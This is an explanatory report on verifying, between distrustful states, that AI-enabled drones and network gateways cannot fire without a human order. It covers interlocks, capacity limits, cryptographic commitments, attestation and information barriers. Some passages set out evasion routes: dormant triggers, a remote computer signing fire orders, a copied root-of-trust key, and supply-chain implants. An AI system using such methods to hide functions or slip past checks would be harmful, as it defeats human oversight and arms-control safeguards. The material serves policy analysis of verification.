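# Verifying AI-enabled mobile devices and networking hardware between parties that distrust each other

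## What each side must prove, and why neither takes the other's word

In arms control, verification is how states check whether the other parties to an agreement are keeping it. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, for example, the United States used purpose-built equipment to confirm that missiles leaving a particular Soviet facility complied with the treaty. Agreements about artificial intelligence (AI) in portable equipment would need something similar, but inspectors would have to look for something much smaller than a missile. A forbidden function may be a software change or one extra connection on a circuit board, inside a drone that looks and flies exactly like a permitted one.

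Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), call the state that must show its compliance the Prover and the state that checks it the Verifier. In a reciprocal agreement, each state takes both roles in turn. AI-enabled devices are physical devices with an AI model embedded in them, and Harack and colleagues assume that they move around and do sensitive work, with autonomous weapons as the standard case. They rate the verifiability of an agreement regulating AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and "limited" after five years of serious effort. They expect the same effort to make rules on computation in data centers, which cannot be verified today, verifiable. Weapons agreements are harder to verify partly because almost any detail of a weapon's design can help an adversary devise countermeasures, so the Prover has good reason to show as little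 as possible (the literature calls this conflict the transparency-security tradeoff).

### A drone and its gateway

Suppose two rival states, A and B, agree that the AI on A's armed drones may navigate and classify the objects it sees, but that only a human operator may release a weapon. Each drone exchanges data with its operators through a portable network gateway, which passes messages between the drone's radio link and A's military network. State A is the Prover and state B is the Verifier.

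The gateway matters because, as Harack and colleagues point out, an automated system elsewhere could send the command to fire even if the drone's own AI has no access to the weapon. This arrangement would be less capable than a fully autonomous drone, since the drone would have to stay in contact and jamming makes contact unreliable. But B would still be unlikely to regard it as compliance. B therefore needs evidence about what passes through the gateway as well as what is inside the drone.

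A channel is any path by which information can enter or leave a device or facility, whether or not the designers intended it. The drone's radio link is a channel, as are the socket that technicians use for repairs and, less obviously, the electricity supply. Harack and colleagues cite work in which someone who measures an AI chip's power consumption a thousand times a second can extract data from the chip, even when it encrypts its work to hide it from the operator.

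### Three claims about one drone

When A declares that its drone complies, it is making three claims. The design claim is that if this type of drone is built according to its drawings and code, the AI has no means of operating the weapon release. The match claim is that the drone in front of the inspector follows those drawings. The integrity claim is that nobody has changed that drone since the inspector examined it.

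Any one of these claims can be false while the other two are true. State A could submit an honest design and then build ten of every hundred drones to a different one. It could also build all hundred honestly and load a new AI model the week after the inspectors leave, which Harack and colleagues call the software update problem. The claims also take different amounts of work to check. B has to settle the design claim once for each type of drone, but it has to settle the match claim for every drone, or at least a random sample, and keep renewing its confidence in the integrity claim for as long as the drone stays in service.

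A wants to know the same three things about anything from outside, such as a foreign chip in the gateway or a sensor that B's inspectors bring: what it is designed to do, whether this particular unit matches that design, and who has had access to it since.

### Why "it does nothing else" is harder to prove than "it does this"

Showing that a device can do something is usually easy. A can fly the drone around a course while B's inspectors watch. In the extreme case, according to Harack and colleagues, the established way for a state to prove that it has nuclear weapons is to detonate one. But to verify that the drone cannot release a weapon on the AI's decision, B has to rule out every way in which it might. A wire might connect the AI processor to the release mechanism, or there might be an indirect route through the flight computer. Software might also lie dormant until a particular signal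 arrives.

Testing is a poor way to find dormant software. If a hidden function responds only to one particular 64-bit number, there are 2^64 possibilities, about 1.8 × 10^19, so an inspector who tried a billion every second would need roughly 585 years to try them all. If B is worried about a function that the designers meant to hide, it therefore learns very little from ten thousand test flights in which the drone behaves well.

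Harack and colleagues note that miniaturization makes matters worse, because a smaller transmitter is easier to conceal. They describe how verification practice copes with the asymmetry by starting from a limited number of concrete statements the Prover makes about objects it has declared, and by searching separately for omissions. In the drone case, B can hope to settle what a declared drone does. Examining the declared fleet will not reveal an undeclared second fleet in another hangar, so finding that fleet is a matter for intelligence services.

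Narrowing the promise also helps. An inspector trying to confirm that "this drone does nothing else" has no clear point at which to stop searching. "No electrical path connects the AI processor to the release circuit" is still a negative claim, but an engineer can list the places where such a path would have to run.

### Who could alter a device, and when

The adversary here is a state, with years to prepare and access to factories and freight companies. Harack and colleagues cite a 2024 RAND study that found few institutions, if any, can realistically defend themselves against sustained attacks from the most capable states. The Prover may alter its own equipment to hide a forbidden function, and the Verifier or a third state may alter the Prover's equipment to spy on the Prover or disable the equipment. The best-known public cases are of the second kind, so they are evidence of what a capable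 intelligence service can do to a supply chain, but only indirect evidence of how a state would cheat on a treaty.

One of them concerns network equipment. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010) is an internal article of the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked by the former contractor Edward Snowden and made public in 2014. It describes how staff intercepted shipments of servers and routers on their way to foreign targets, took them to a secret location, installed "beacon implants" and sent the packages on. One implant sent a signal back only after several months. The agency knew that the equipment was meant for the internet backbone of Syria's state telecommunications company, but learned only later that the mobile network used the same backbone. It then collected call records that included the callers' locations.

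Dark Reading's *NSA Reportedly Adds Backdoors To US-Made Routers* quotes the journalist Glenn Greenwald as saying that the agency repackaged the devices "with a factory seal". If that is right, an intact seal did not show a customer that the device was untouched. The manufacturer may have known no more than the customer. Schneier's *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (2015) notes that one photograph showed staff opening a Cisco box, and that Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama. In its public response, *Customer Recommendations*, Cisco said it had found no information in the disclosure about specific Cisco products or how the implants worked, so it could tell customers little about how to check their own routers.

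In September 2024 pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded across Lebanon, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed 39 people and wounded more than 3,400, according to a Reuters report in Business Day, *Pager attacks on Hezbollah approved by Netanyahu* (2024). Israel's prime minister told his cabinet that November that he had approved the operation. A Reuters investigation in The Japan Times (2024), based on a Lebanese source and photographs of a dismantled battery pack, found that the battery concealed plastic explosive and a detonator that X-rays did not reveal. The agents behind the operation also created false online shops and posts about the battery, because a bulky new product with no history might have aroused suspicion.

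Hezbollah checked the pagers for explosives when they arrived in February 2024 and reported nothing suspicious, according to Deccan Herald's *How Israel's bulky pager fooled Hezbollah* (2024). Schneier's *More Details on Israel Sabotaging Hezbollah Pagers and Walkie-Talkies* quotes a press account in which officials believed the group had even taken some of them apart. These accounts rest largely on unnamed officials, some of whom had reason to admire the operation, and an armed group's checks are presumably weaker than a state laboratory's. The case is still instructive because the deception was part of the product from the start. A buyer who compared one such pager with another would have found them alike, because the match claim was true even though the design claim was false.

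At every stage of a device's life, both sides of an agreement have comparable opportunities:

| Stage | How the Prover could cheat | How the Verifier or a third state could interfere | Claim at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Its engineers leave a route from the AI to the weapon release out of the drawings | A foreign supplier builds a hidden function into the product, as with the pagers | Design |
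| Fabrication | Its factory builds some units to a second, secret design | A foreign chip factory adds circuitry that the approved design lacks | Match |
| Shipping | It swaps approved units for others on the way to the base | An intelligence service opens the crate and adds an implant, as with the routers | Match, or integrity if the inspection came first |
| Installation | Its technicians give the gateway a second, undeclared connection | A contractor or inspector leaves a listening device behind | Integrity |
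| Maintenance | It loads a different AI model during a repair | A supplier delivers altered spare parts or software updates | Integrity |
| Use in the field | Its operators modify drones where no inspector can follow | An adversary captures a drone and extracts its secrets, or slips altered equipment back into service | Integrity |

An inspection can only cover the stages that come before it. If B examines the drones when they arrive at the base, it might notice changes made in the factory or in transit, but not changes made later in the workshop.

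### When the checking equipment is itself the threat

State B might propose to attach a channel monitor to A's gateway. This narrow-purpose hardware sits on the communication link and records either the traffic or a cryptographic commitment to it that can be checked later. To A, this is a rival intelligence power's device on a military network, and it could copy messages or cut the link at the start of a war. Even a monitor that does only what B claims may collect too much. Harack and colleagues point out that a sensor reading with an exact timestamp can help locate the equipment that produced it.

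In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a study of large data centers, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also warn that verification without adequate restraint could compromise sensitive information. They want both sides to vet and constrain any device that taps a network or measures power, and they note that many of the technologies they discuss have yet to be built or stress-tested. Harack and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about the effect on security. They argue that any channel an attacker could use can also carry evidence of compliance, and that the attention verification brings to these channels might leave the Prover's equipment more secure than before, though this would take extensive practical work on each one.

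B worries that A could alter the monitor to report only favorable results, since it will stay on A's territory. B therefore wants assurance that the monitor reports truthfully, which inspectors call authentication, while A wants assurance that it leaks nothing, which they call certification.

A commercial dispute has already shown that a hardware control meant to enforce one country's rules can look to another country like a way for a foreign power to reach into its computers. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the American chip company Nvidia over the H20, a processor that Nvidia had designed to comply with US export restrictions. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks", citing unnamed American experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology for tracking, locating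 and remotely disabling its chips. The regulator also pointed to a call by US lawmakers for tracking functions on exported chips. The Chip Security Act, a US bill of May 2025, would have required "security mechanisms" to detect smuggling.

Nvidia denied the allegation to reporters and in a blog post, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. In it, Nvidia argues that any built-in remote control would help hackers, and cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip with built-in government access in which researchers found basic flaws. This is a serious argument against adding such controls, but it isn't evidence that the H20 lacks them, and the post includes no test that a skeptical customer could use to check. Nvidia may well be telling the truth, but it was asking a government that had no reason to take its word to believe that a chip with billions of transistors contained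 no such controls.

Two weeks later Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers. The trackers were in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers, according to *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025). The report makes the suspicion behind the charge against the H20 harder to dismiss, though it doesn't support the charge itself, since a tracker added to a shipment is not a function of the chip.

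### Hashes, commitments, signatures and roots of trust

Some of the evidence the two sides can exchange is mathematical and relies on a few standard tools. One is the hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single character of the file gives a completely different one. With a well-designed function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a string. State B can therefore recognize an AI model of many gigabytes by a string that fits on one line.

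A cryptographic commitment uses this to fix data now and reveal it later. Suppose that A wants to commit to a flight log *m*. It picks a long random number *r*, computes

*c* = H(*r*, *m*)

where H is the hash function, and gives *c* to B. Later, at a time and place that suit it, A reveals *r* and *m*. B repeats the computation and checks that it gets *c* again. A cannot substitute another log, because it would have to find one that produces the same string, and B cannot work out the log from *c* alone. The random number matters when the data is easy to guess. If the log contained only the word "yes" or "no", B could otherwise hash both words and see which one fitted.

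A commitment to an AI model, also called a model fingerprint, identifies one exact model without revealing its contents. Commitments also let one party check a large body of secret data by having the other open a small random sample, which works well against widespread cheating. If A has committed to the logs of 1,000 flights and falsified 100 of them, and B inspects 30 at random, the chance that B misses every false one is about 0.9^30, or 4 percent. But if A has falsified only one log, B has a 97 percent chance of missing it, so sampling works badly when a single flight matters.

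Commitments are also limited because they bind A to whatever data it supplied, whether or not that data is true. If A commits to a false log, the log will still match its commitment string.

A digital signature helps establish who supplied the data. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives to everyone. It computes the signature from the private key and the hash of a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. A machine can have its own private key, so A's drone could sign a report on the software it has loaded, and B could check the signature from another continent. This procedure is called remote attestation.

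All of this is in daily use, and the security of internet commerce depends on it. The weak point is the component that holds the private key, called the root of trust because all later checks depend on its integrity. If A copies the key out of the drone's chip, it can use an ordinary computer to sign the reports that a compliant drone would have signed, and B will see nothing wrong. Some commercial AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, already contain such keys, but Harack and colleagues note that Nvidia did not intend the security features of that chip generation to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers the commercial technology probably good enough for civilian models, but thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it. The equipment for drones is even less mature. Harack and colleagues know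 of no existing hardware and facilities that would let a state load an approved model into a weapon, fingerprint it there and check it again later, and they guess that creating them would take several years of focused work. Both states would also have to ask how the chip that holds the key was designed, manufactured and subsequently handled.

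## Showing that a device's hardware cannot do more than declared

State A can replace a drone's software overnight, but it has to open the case to add a wire. The design claim is therefore more reliable when it rests on hardware. Harack and colleagues describe two ways to base the claim on hardware. A can reveal enough of the design to show that the AI cannot access a forbidden function, such as firing, or it can show that the device's processor, memory, internal bandwidth or power supply is too limited for the forbidden task.

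Both methods examine physical objects instead of trying to predict what an AI model will do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and that no comparable method can detect an AI system's harmful outcomes before they happen. Following a wire or counting memory chips is at least a physical measurement of the kind arms control has relied on.

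### From the camera to the release circuit

In A's drone, the camera sends images to the AI processor, which labels the objects in them and works out where the drone is. The processor passes its results to the flight computer, which controls the motors. The weapon hangs from a latch that opens only when current flows through an electromagnet, and a separate release circuit switches that current on and off. In a compliant design, the release circuit has its own small controller and radio receiver, and no wire connects it to the AI processor or the flight computer. The circuit switches the current on only after receiving an order with a valid digital signature from a human operator's console. Engineers call this arrangement an interlock.

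B's inspector would do best to start at the latch and work backwards, because anything that opens the latch electrically has to put current through the electromagnet. The inspector follows the electromagnet's two wires to the switch, then follows every input to the switch's controller, checking what each one connects to.

Some of the answers may cast doubt on the claim that no electrical path connects the AI processor to the release circuit. The two probably share a battery, and a shared supply line can carry a signal as well as power. Technicians load the controller's code through a socket, and if the flight computer is connected to that socket, it might be able to replace the code. The designers may also have used one radio for both steering and release to save weight. In that case the order to fire passes through the flight computer, which also takes instructions from the AI, so the claim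 is false even if the present software never uses that path.

Harack and colleagues suggest that A could show the drawings and documents to an agent of the Verifier, such as a neutral party. The agent might also need a physical demonstration, repeated in some way for every device of the type. Tracing the wires would not show the circuits inside a chip, so B would need imaging to see those. A could also rewire the drone after the inspection, but reinspection, a whistleblower or captured wreckage might expose the change.

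This kind of interlock suits a drone that drops or launches a weapon, but a one-way attack drone destroys itself on its target, so its flight controls are part of the weapon. If an operator arms the warhead before launch, whatever steers the drone afterwards determines what it hits. An agreement on such drones would have to keep the AI from steering the final approach, or require a person to arm the warhead by radio near the target. Either rule would remove much of the reason for putting AI on the drone.

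### Opening one part of the drone and keeping the rest closed

B may not need to see everything. *AI Verification: Mechanisms to Ensure AI Arms Control Compliance* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) proposes dividing a machine into verification zones, which inspectors may examine, and quarantine zones, which stay closed. Inspectors assume that every quarantine zone contains AI and check only where the instructions entering a verification zone come from. In the paper's example of a military drone, the weapon subsystem is open and fuel management stays closed. The drone fails the inspection if the weapon can take instructions from a closed part, and passes if instructions can come only from another open part that contains no AI.

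The zones can be separated by an air gap, meaning that there is no physical connection between them. Mittelsteadt also describes software checkpoints that let some instructions through and block others. One version would let a navigation AI send target coordinates to the weapon but block an instruction to fire. Its code could be short enough for an inspector to understand. But A could alter the software after the inspection more easily than it could add a wire between the zones, so for a function as important as weapon release, the air gap is better evidence.

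Mittelsteadt acknowledges that many existing systems are too interconnected to divide in this way and that forcing instructions through a checkpoint may slow a machine down. The zones would therefore suit new designs better than systems already in use. They are still only a proposal, which he presents as a starting point for engineers.

Mittelsteadt also suggests a cruder check, looking for specialized AI chips. In this example, the chip in A's AI processor is allowed, so the check would matter only inside the release circuit, where a simple controller should be enough. He expects expensive autonomous systems to need AI chips because they have to react quickly, but warns that ordinary processors might be enough for small drones. He therefore recommends the check as a first pass to decide which systems need closer scrutiny.

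### How large a model fits into two gigabytes

The second method needs no map of the wiring. Suppose A declares that its device has 2 gigabytes (GB) of memory, which is 16 billion bits. An AI model consists mainly of numbers called parameters, and engineers can often compress each of them to 4 bits without losing too much quality. The memory then holds at most

16 billion bits ÷ 4 bits per parameter = 4 billion parameters.

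The real number is lower because the operating system and the camera images also need space. To produce an output, the processor has to read all 2 GB of parameters from memory. If the connection carries 10 GB a second, this takes a fifth of a second, so the device can run the full model about five times a second. A language model usually produces one word or fragment of a word on each run, so this one would produce text roughly as fast as people talk.

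| Model | Memory for its parameters | Complete readings per second at 10 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters at 4 bits | 2 GB | 5 |
| 1 billion parameters at 4 bits | 0.5 GB | 20 |
| 10 million parameters at 8 bits | 0.01 GB | 1,000 |

These limits are useful to B because they don't depend on A's honesty about its software, but they are looser than they look. At 2 bits per parameter, the same memory holds 8 billion parameters, probably with some loss of quality. A processor can also apply each parameter it reads to many pieces of input at once, so five readings a second can cover far more than five pieces of data. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each output, so they need to read less memory.

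B also has to establish that the device has no more than 2 GB of memory. The inspector has to search the board physically, including the memory in the flight computer, camera and radio, and look for sockets that would accept a memory card. Filling the memory with random data and reading it back would only show that the device has at least 2 GB, because a second memory chip might take no part in the test. Similarly, a limit on electric power has to apply to the supply line that feeds the processor, because the battery that turns the propellers can also run a small computer.

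### What small models already do

In Harack and colleagues' version of the argument, the hardware falls short of what full autonomy requires. But choosing a target takes much less computing than "full autonomy" suggests. As International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* explains, developers train small vision systems on thousands of images to recognize broad categories, such as military trucks or fuel tanks, and the drone then searches its camera image for matching objects.

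Ukrainian military intelligence attributes this ability to the V2U, a Russian one-way attack drone. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), the drone's computer is a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia AI module, mounted on a Chinese circuit board. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous system in combat. Bondar relies on Ukrainian analysis of intercepted V2Us, which lacked the components an operator would need to control them but had enough computing power to select targets. TechRadar cautions that Ukrainian intelligence classified the V2U as an AI weapon and that this has not been independently confirmed.

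More detailed evidence comes from a Russian drone that killed three civilians near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which relays a New York Times investigation, reports that operators sent the drone to the gas station and that its AI chose the final target, apparently propane tanks. Researchers examined a computer module recovered from wreckage and found images of the terrain and code listing the kinds of object the system had learned to attack. The investigators were largely on one side of the war, but Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the recovered hardware was its Jetson Orin, a civilian product that costs several hundred dollars. The drone failed to get around a building and exploded before it reached the tanks, but inexpensive hardware was apparently enough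 to choose a target.

A Jetson Orin is much more powerful than the hypothetical 2 GB device, so these cases don't show by themselves that 2 GB is enough, but the size of the models does. The V2U runs YOLOv5, a freely available program for detecting objects in images, according to *Blitzkrieg* (elmerdata, 2026), a blog essay that draws on Bondar's study. The smaller versions of YOLOv5 have fewer than 10 million parameters, which at 8 bits each would take up about half a percent of the 2 GB. If such a model needs 20 billion arithmetic operations per image, processing 30 images a second takes 0.6 trillion operations a second. International Business Times reports that the Jetson Orin in another Russian drone, the MS001, can perform 67 trillion a second, more than a hundred times as many.

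A capacity limit can't replace the interlock in the agreement between A and B. The agreement allows A's AI to classify the objects it sees, and a limit tight enough to stop it from picking out a truck to attack would also stop it from recognizing trucks. The forbidden drone and the permitted one could run the same vision model on the same processor and differ only in whether the result can reach the release circuit.

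Limits of this kind might still help keep large general-purpose models out of portable equipment. But a device that produces only five word fragments a second can write a hundred-fragment plan in 20 seconds, which is too slow to dodge an interceptor but fast enough to choose a route. The limit would also weaken over time, because a device that is too small for a task this year may be able to do it later with a better model on the same hardware. Mittelsteadt warned in 2021 that more efficient AI designs could run on less capable chips.

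### When the order to fire comes from outside

An interlock does not stop a remote computer from giving the order to fire. State A issues the signing keys for its own consoles, so it could give a key to that computer too. The drone's AI would report a target over the ordinary radio link, and a program behind the gateway would send back a signed order to fire. B could take the drone apart and find nothing wrong, because the violation would be in the remote computer.

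The same gap appears in a dispute about commercial AI. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes OpenAI's head of national security defending the company's agreement with the Pentagon. She argued that autonomous systems need a model running on the device, and that offering OpenAI's models only through the cloud ensures that nobody can integrate them directly into weapons. A cloud-only rule keeps a model off a weapon's own computer, but a model in a data center could still send the weapon orders over a communication link unless another rule or safeguard prevents it.

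The interlock still limits a state that cheats, because its drones can attack only while the link is open. Suppose jamming cuts off 40 of A's 100 drones just before they would fire. Only 60 can then attack, whereas all 100 could have done so with onboard control. A would lose the same 40 if it complied and used human operators. The loophole therefore lets A decide faster and use fewer operators, but it doesn't protect A against jamming, which Bondar identifies as a main reason Russia is moving control onto the drone.

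A drone that relies on a distant computer needs a link to it, but the link only has to work for a moment. Because the onboard AI may classify objects, the drone can send a short description of the target instead of streaming video, and it needs only a short reply. Harack and colleagues also note that some remotely piloted weapons trail a fiber-optic cable, which jamming does not affect. Such a drone can go only as far as its cable reaches, but within that distance the loophole has little downside for A.

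Response times could reveal that a computer is signing the orders instead of a person. If signed orders regularly come back a tenth of a second after the drone reports a target, no human has looked at the picture. A can make the computer wait ten seconds before replying, but A then loses most of the speed it cheated to gain. To notice either pattern, B would need evidence from the gateway, which an inspection of the drone does not provide.

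Whether this is good enough depends on what B fears. Mittelsteadt quotes a standard from Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought verification effective if it caught any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond. A reliable interlock deals with most of the threat if B mainly fears swarms that go on attacking after losing contact with their operators, but the remote computer defeats the agreement completely if B wants a human to make every decision to kill. Harack and colleagues observe that international discussions of autonomous weapons have moved from technical definitions of autonomy toward whether a responsible chain of human command remains in control, which an interlock alone can't settle.

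### What an inspection gives away

The main objection to both methods is that A may be right to refuse them even if it has nothing to hide about the AI. To check the release circuit, B's inspectors have to examine its receiver, and they may learn which frequencies it uses and so how to jam it. B's engineers can use measurements of the memory and processor to estimate how large a vision model the drone carries and how easily camouflage might fool it. The battery's size suggests how far the drone can fly. This information could help B defeat the drone in a war, but B doesn't need it to determine who controls the weapon.

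Drones of one type also share a design, so a weakness that B finds in the inspected unit may exist in the whole fleet until A can replace the part. If A refuses an inspection, B learns very little, because an honest state protecting its weapons and a dishonest state hiding a forbidden connection would both want to keep inspectors out. Harack and colleagues conclude that both hardware methods appear technically possible, but that it is unclear whether anyone can carry them out in a way that states will accept.

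The wreckage from Ukraine illustrates how much close inspection can reveal. Investigators learned which kinds of object the software searched for, and a defender who knows that can hide or disguise those objects. Bondar reports that V2Us appear to use visual markings to coordinate in groups, another detail that would be more useful for air defense than for treaty inspection.

But the objection is weaker for drones already used in combat. Once a few have crashed on enemy territory, an inspection may add little to what the enemy has learned from the wreckage. The objection is strongest for weapons that a state keeps in reserve, because their secrets are still intact. A treaty between rivals at peace would mostly cover such weapons.

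### Why some weapons are easier to inspect than others

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) traces the term "transparency-security tradeoff" to the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who regard this tradeoff as the main obstacle to arms control. States have still reached verifiable agreements in some cases. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) try to explain why this is possible for some technologies and not others.

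The first property is distinguishability, meaning how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical appearance, how developers make it, where and how its owners deploy it, and how quickly they could convert it from one use to the other. The harder the two uses are to tell apart, the more closely B has to look. The second property is integration, meaning how widely a country's armed forces and economy use the technology. A cheap technology with many uses tends to be highly integrated. Inspecting it is then more dangerous for A, because the inspector also learns about equipment the agreement does not cover.

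| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles from the 1970s | Close inspection is necessary but tolerable, as with nuclear technology |
| Many uses | States rely on their own intelligence or restricted inspections, as with warships and aircraft | Close inspection is both necessary and dangerous, as with drones since 2006 |

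Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". Drones moved into it over time. Between 1982 and 2006, military drones were easy to distinguish and had few civilian uses, and an agreement limited them without on-site inspection. Commercial competition then made small drones cheap and common, and many military models now look like civilian ones. To check a limit on armed drones, inspectors might have to visit civilian factories. There they could learn how many military drones the country could build in wartime, and they could copy the design of a commercial power system.

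The best-documented case in the dead zone is the attempt to ban anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In negotiations that began in 1978, the Soviet Union wanted the ban to cover the US Space Shuttle. The United States replied that the shuttle was not a weapon, but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because some systems built for other purposes had anti-satellite capabilities. It also said that the information inspections disclosed could pose an unacceptable risk.

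Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 technologies into 29 cases, counting some technologies more than once to cover different periods. Five cases fell into the dead zone. Four of these produced no agreement, and the fifth produced the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol. This fits their theory, but five cases are few, and the researchers judged both the technologies and the outcomes themselves. One of the five is motor vehicles, which states may have had little interest in limiting anyway. For AI, they predict that the conflict between detecting violations and protecting secrets will prevent cooperation.

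Their measure also fits the agreement between A and B imperfectly, because B needs to tell a permitted armed drone from a forbidden armed drone, rather than a military drone from a civilian one. The two armed drones may look identical from outside, so B still needs to inspect closely, but only one circuit on a declared weapon and nothing in the civilian drone industry. That request is smaller than the ones that failed in the past, and possibly more tolerable.

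### Ways to reveal less

Vaynman and Volpe deliberately hold monitoring technology constant in their theory. If inspectors could confirm, without learning anything else, that a drone's AI is not connected to its weapon, the drone could be safe to inspect even if it were hard to distinguish and widely used. Harack and colleagues think such privacy-preserving methods could make both hardware approaches workable. They describe the methods as speculative but theoretically possible, and point to equipment used under the INF Treaty and to proposals for inspecting nuclear warheads without revealing their design.

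*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is more optimistic. It finds that secure, affordable and privacy-preserving ways of checking hardware, along with some other preparations, would make the foreseeable difficulties no greater than those nuclear arms control has successfully handled. However, it is mainly about AI development on thousands of specialized chips, which are easier to find and count than the parts inside a drone. It also notes that nuclear inspectors have never had to verify how someone uses information technology, so their experience offers no obvious model.

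A could also design the drone so that the part B needs to see contains no secrets. Mittelsteadt expects that states would keep secret technology out of any zone they knew inspectors would open. A and B might also agree on a standard release module, built from a published design and used in every covered drone. An inspector would compare the module with the design, then check that nothing else connects to the latch.

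The radio would still be a problem, because A would want to keep its frequencies secret. A could keep the radio in the closed part of the drone and have the module check the signature on each order. The AI in the closed part could then pass orders along but could not forge one without the signing key. B would have to trust that A had not stored a copy of the key beside the AI, which is much harder to verify than the absence of a wire.

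The history of missiles suggests that a change in design can make a technology easier to limit by agreement. In 1964 a proposed freeze on ballistic missiles failed partly because the Soviet military and space programs used the same rockets and launch sites. The United States wanted inspections to tell the two programs apart, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, military missiles stood in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and launched from well-known centers. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Vaynman and Volpe credit this change more than any improvement in spy satellites. But the superpowers had not redesigned their missiles to help inspectors, so the case doesn't show that rivals would deliberately do so.

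A and B could instead regulate something that B can see without opening the drone. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) suggest limits on externally observable features of AI-enabled systems, such as size, weight and payload. A payload limit would keep A's electronics private and reduce the harm each drone could do. But A and B would be accepting a different agreement because they could verify it, and that agreement would not settle whether a person or a machine decides to fire.

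States may accept some leakage if the danger is great enough. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that agreements to restrain the development of superintelligent AI could succeed without an ideal balance between transparency and security. This argument is weaker for ordinary drones. Harack and colleagues note that rival states have accepted important limits on nuclear weapons but not on most conventional arms. They expect any future agreements to concentrate on the weapons that pose the greatest risks. A state might let a rival inspect a weapon whose malfunction could start a major war, but it is less likely to do so for a cheap drone that it expects to lose on its first flight.

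## Inspection equipment that both sides can trust

If A refuses to let B's inspectors look at a drone's radio, an instrument could examine the drone for them and report only whether it complies. Nuclear specialists have worked on such instruments since the late 1980s, because a measurement good enough to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead also reveals something about the warhead's design. But the two sides then have to agree on the instrument.

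### Leaks and false readings

Nuclear inspectors call the state that owns the inspected object the host. The host worries that the instrument will store raw readings for the inspectors to take home, or that a fault will display them. The inspectors worry about false readings, since the instrument is used in the host's building and may stay there overnight. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), the researcher Alexander Glaser explains that a state that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can design one "that always gives you a green light".

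As Kütt and Glaser explain in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019), certification must assure the host that the equipment won't leak information, whether deliberately or through a malfunction. Authentication must assure the inspectors that the equipment has no hidden switch that would let the host change the result.

Providing both assurances is hard because each side wants to be the last to hold the instrument. B wants to take it home after the inspection and dismantle it to check whether A has rigged it. A wants to keep it because its memory may still contain readings from a secret weapon. Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that, after thirty years of research, nobody had demonstrated a system that met both demands at once.

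### How an information barrier works

Most attempts have used an information barrier, which allows a revealing measurement but keeps the readings inside the equipment. The host brings in the object in a closed container, and a detector outside the container records the gamma rays that the radioactive material emits. Each isotope emits gamma rays of characteristic energies, so the spectrum (the number of rays at each energy) shows which materials are present. The spectrum also depends on the materials' mass and arrangement, so the host wants to keep it secret. The detector's signal goes into a sealed unit, where a processor compares the spectrum with a criterion both sides have agreed on. The unit then lights a green or red lamp, which is all the inspectors see, and erases the readings.

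The criterion can be an attribute, a declared property such as a minimum amount of plutonium. It can also be a template, the spectrum of a reference object that the inspectors have good reason to think genuine, perhaps a warhead they picked at random from a deployed missile. Template systems can use simpler detectors and take minutes instead of hours, but someone has to store the template securely between inspections. Glaser and his colleagues have published a template of only twelve numbers, from a 2017 measurement of a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball. They note that such a template for a warhead would typically be highly sensitive.

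A single yes-or-no answer reveals little, but a series of them can reveal much more. If inspectors could choose a new threshold for every test, ten answers could place a secret quantity in one of 1,024 ranges. The two sides therefore have to settle the questions, as well as the equipment, before the inspection.

### Scanning missiles at Votkinsk

The INF Treaty's inspectors needed to find out much less, so they managed without a sealed processor. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled both the SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it permitted. Both left in closed canisters on railcars. According to a history of the inspections on the Federation of American Scientists website, Soviet negotiators themselves proposed imaging devices that would show the length and diameter of the missile inside. The United States supplied CargoScan, an X-ray system that measured the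 missile's second stage as a cable pulled the railcar through.

American inspectors began watching the plant's exits in July 1988, but CargoScan took much longer. Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents, and later the equipment and operating procedures, and the two sides did not install the X-ray source until January 1990. In late February the Soviet side raised concerns about storing data on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. The concern about tape was presumably about certification, since American laboratories could search a stored image for more than a length and a diameter.

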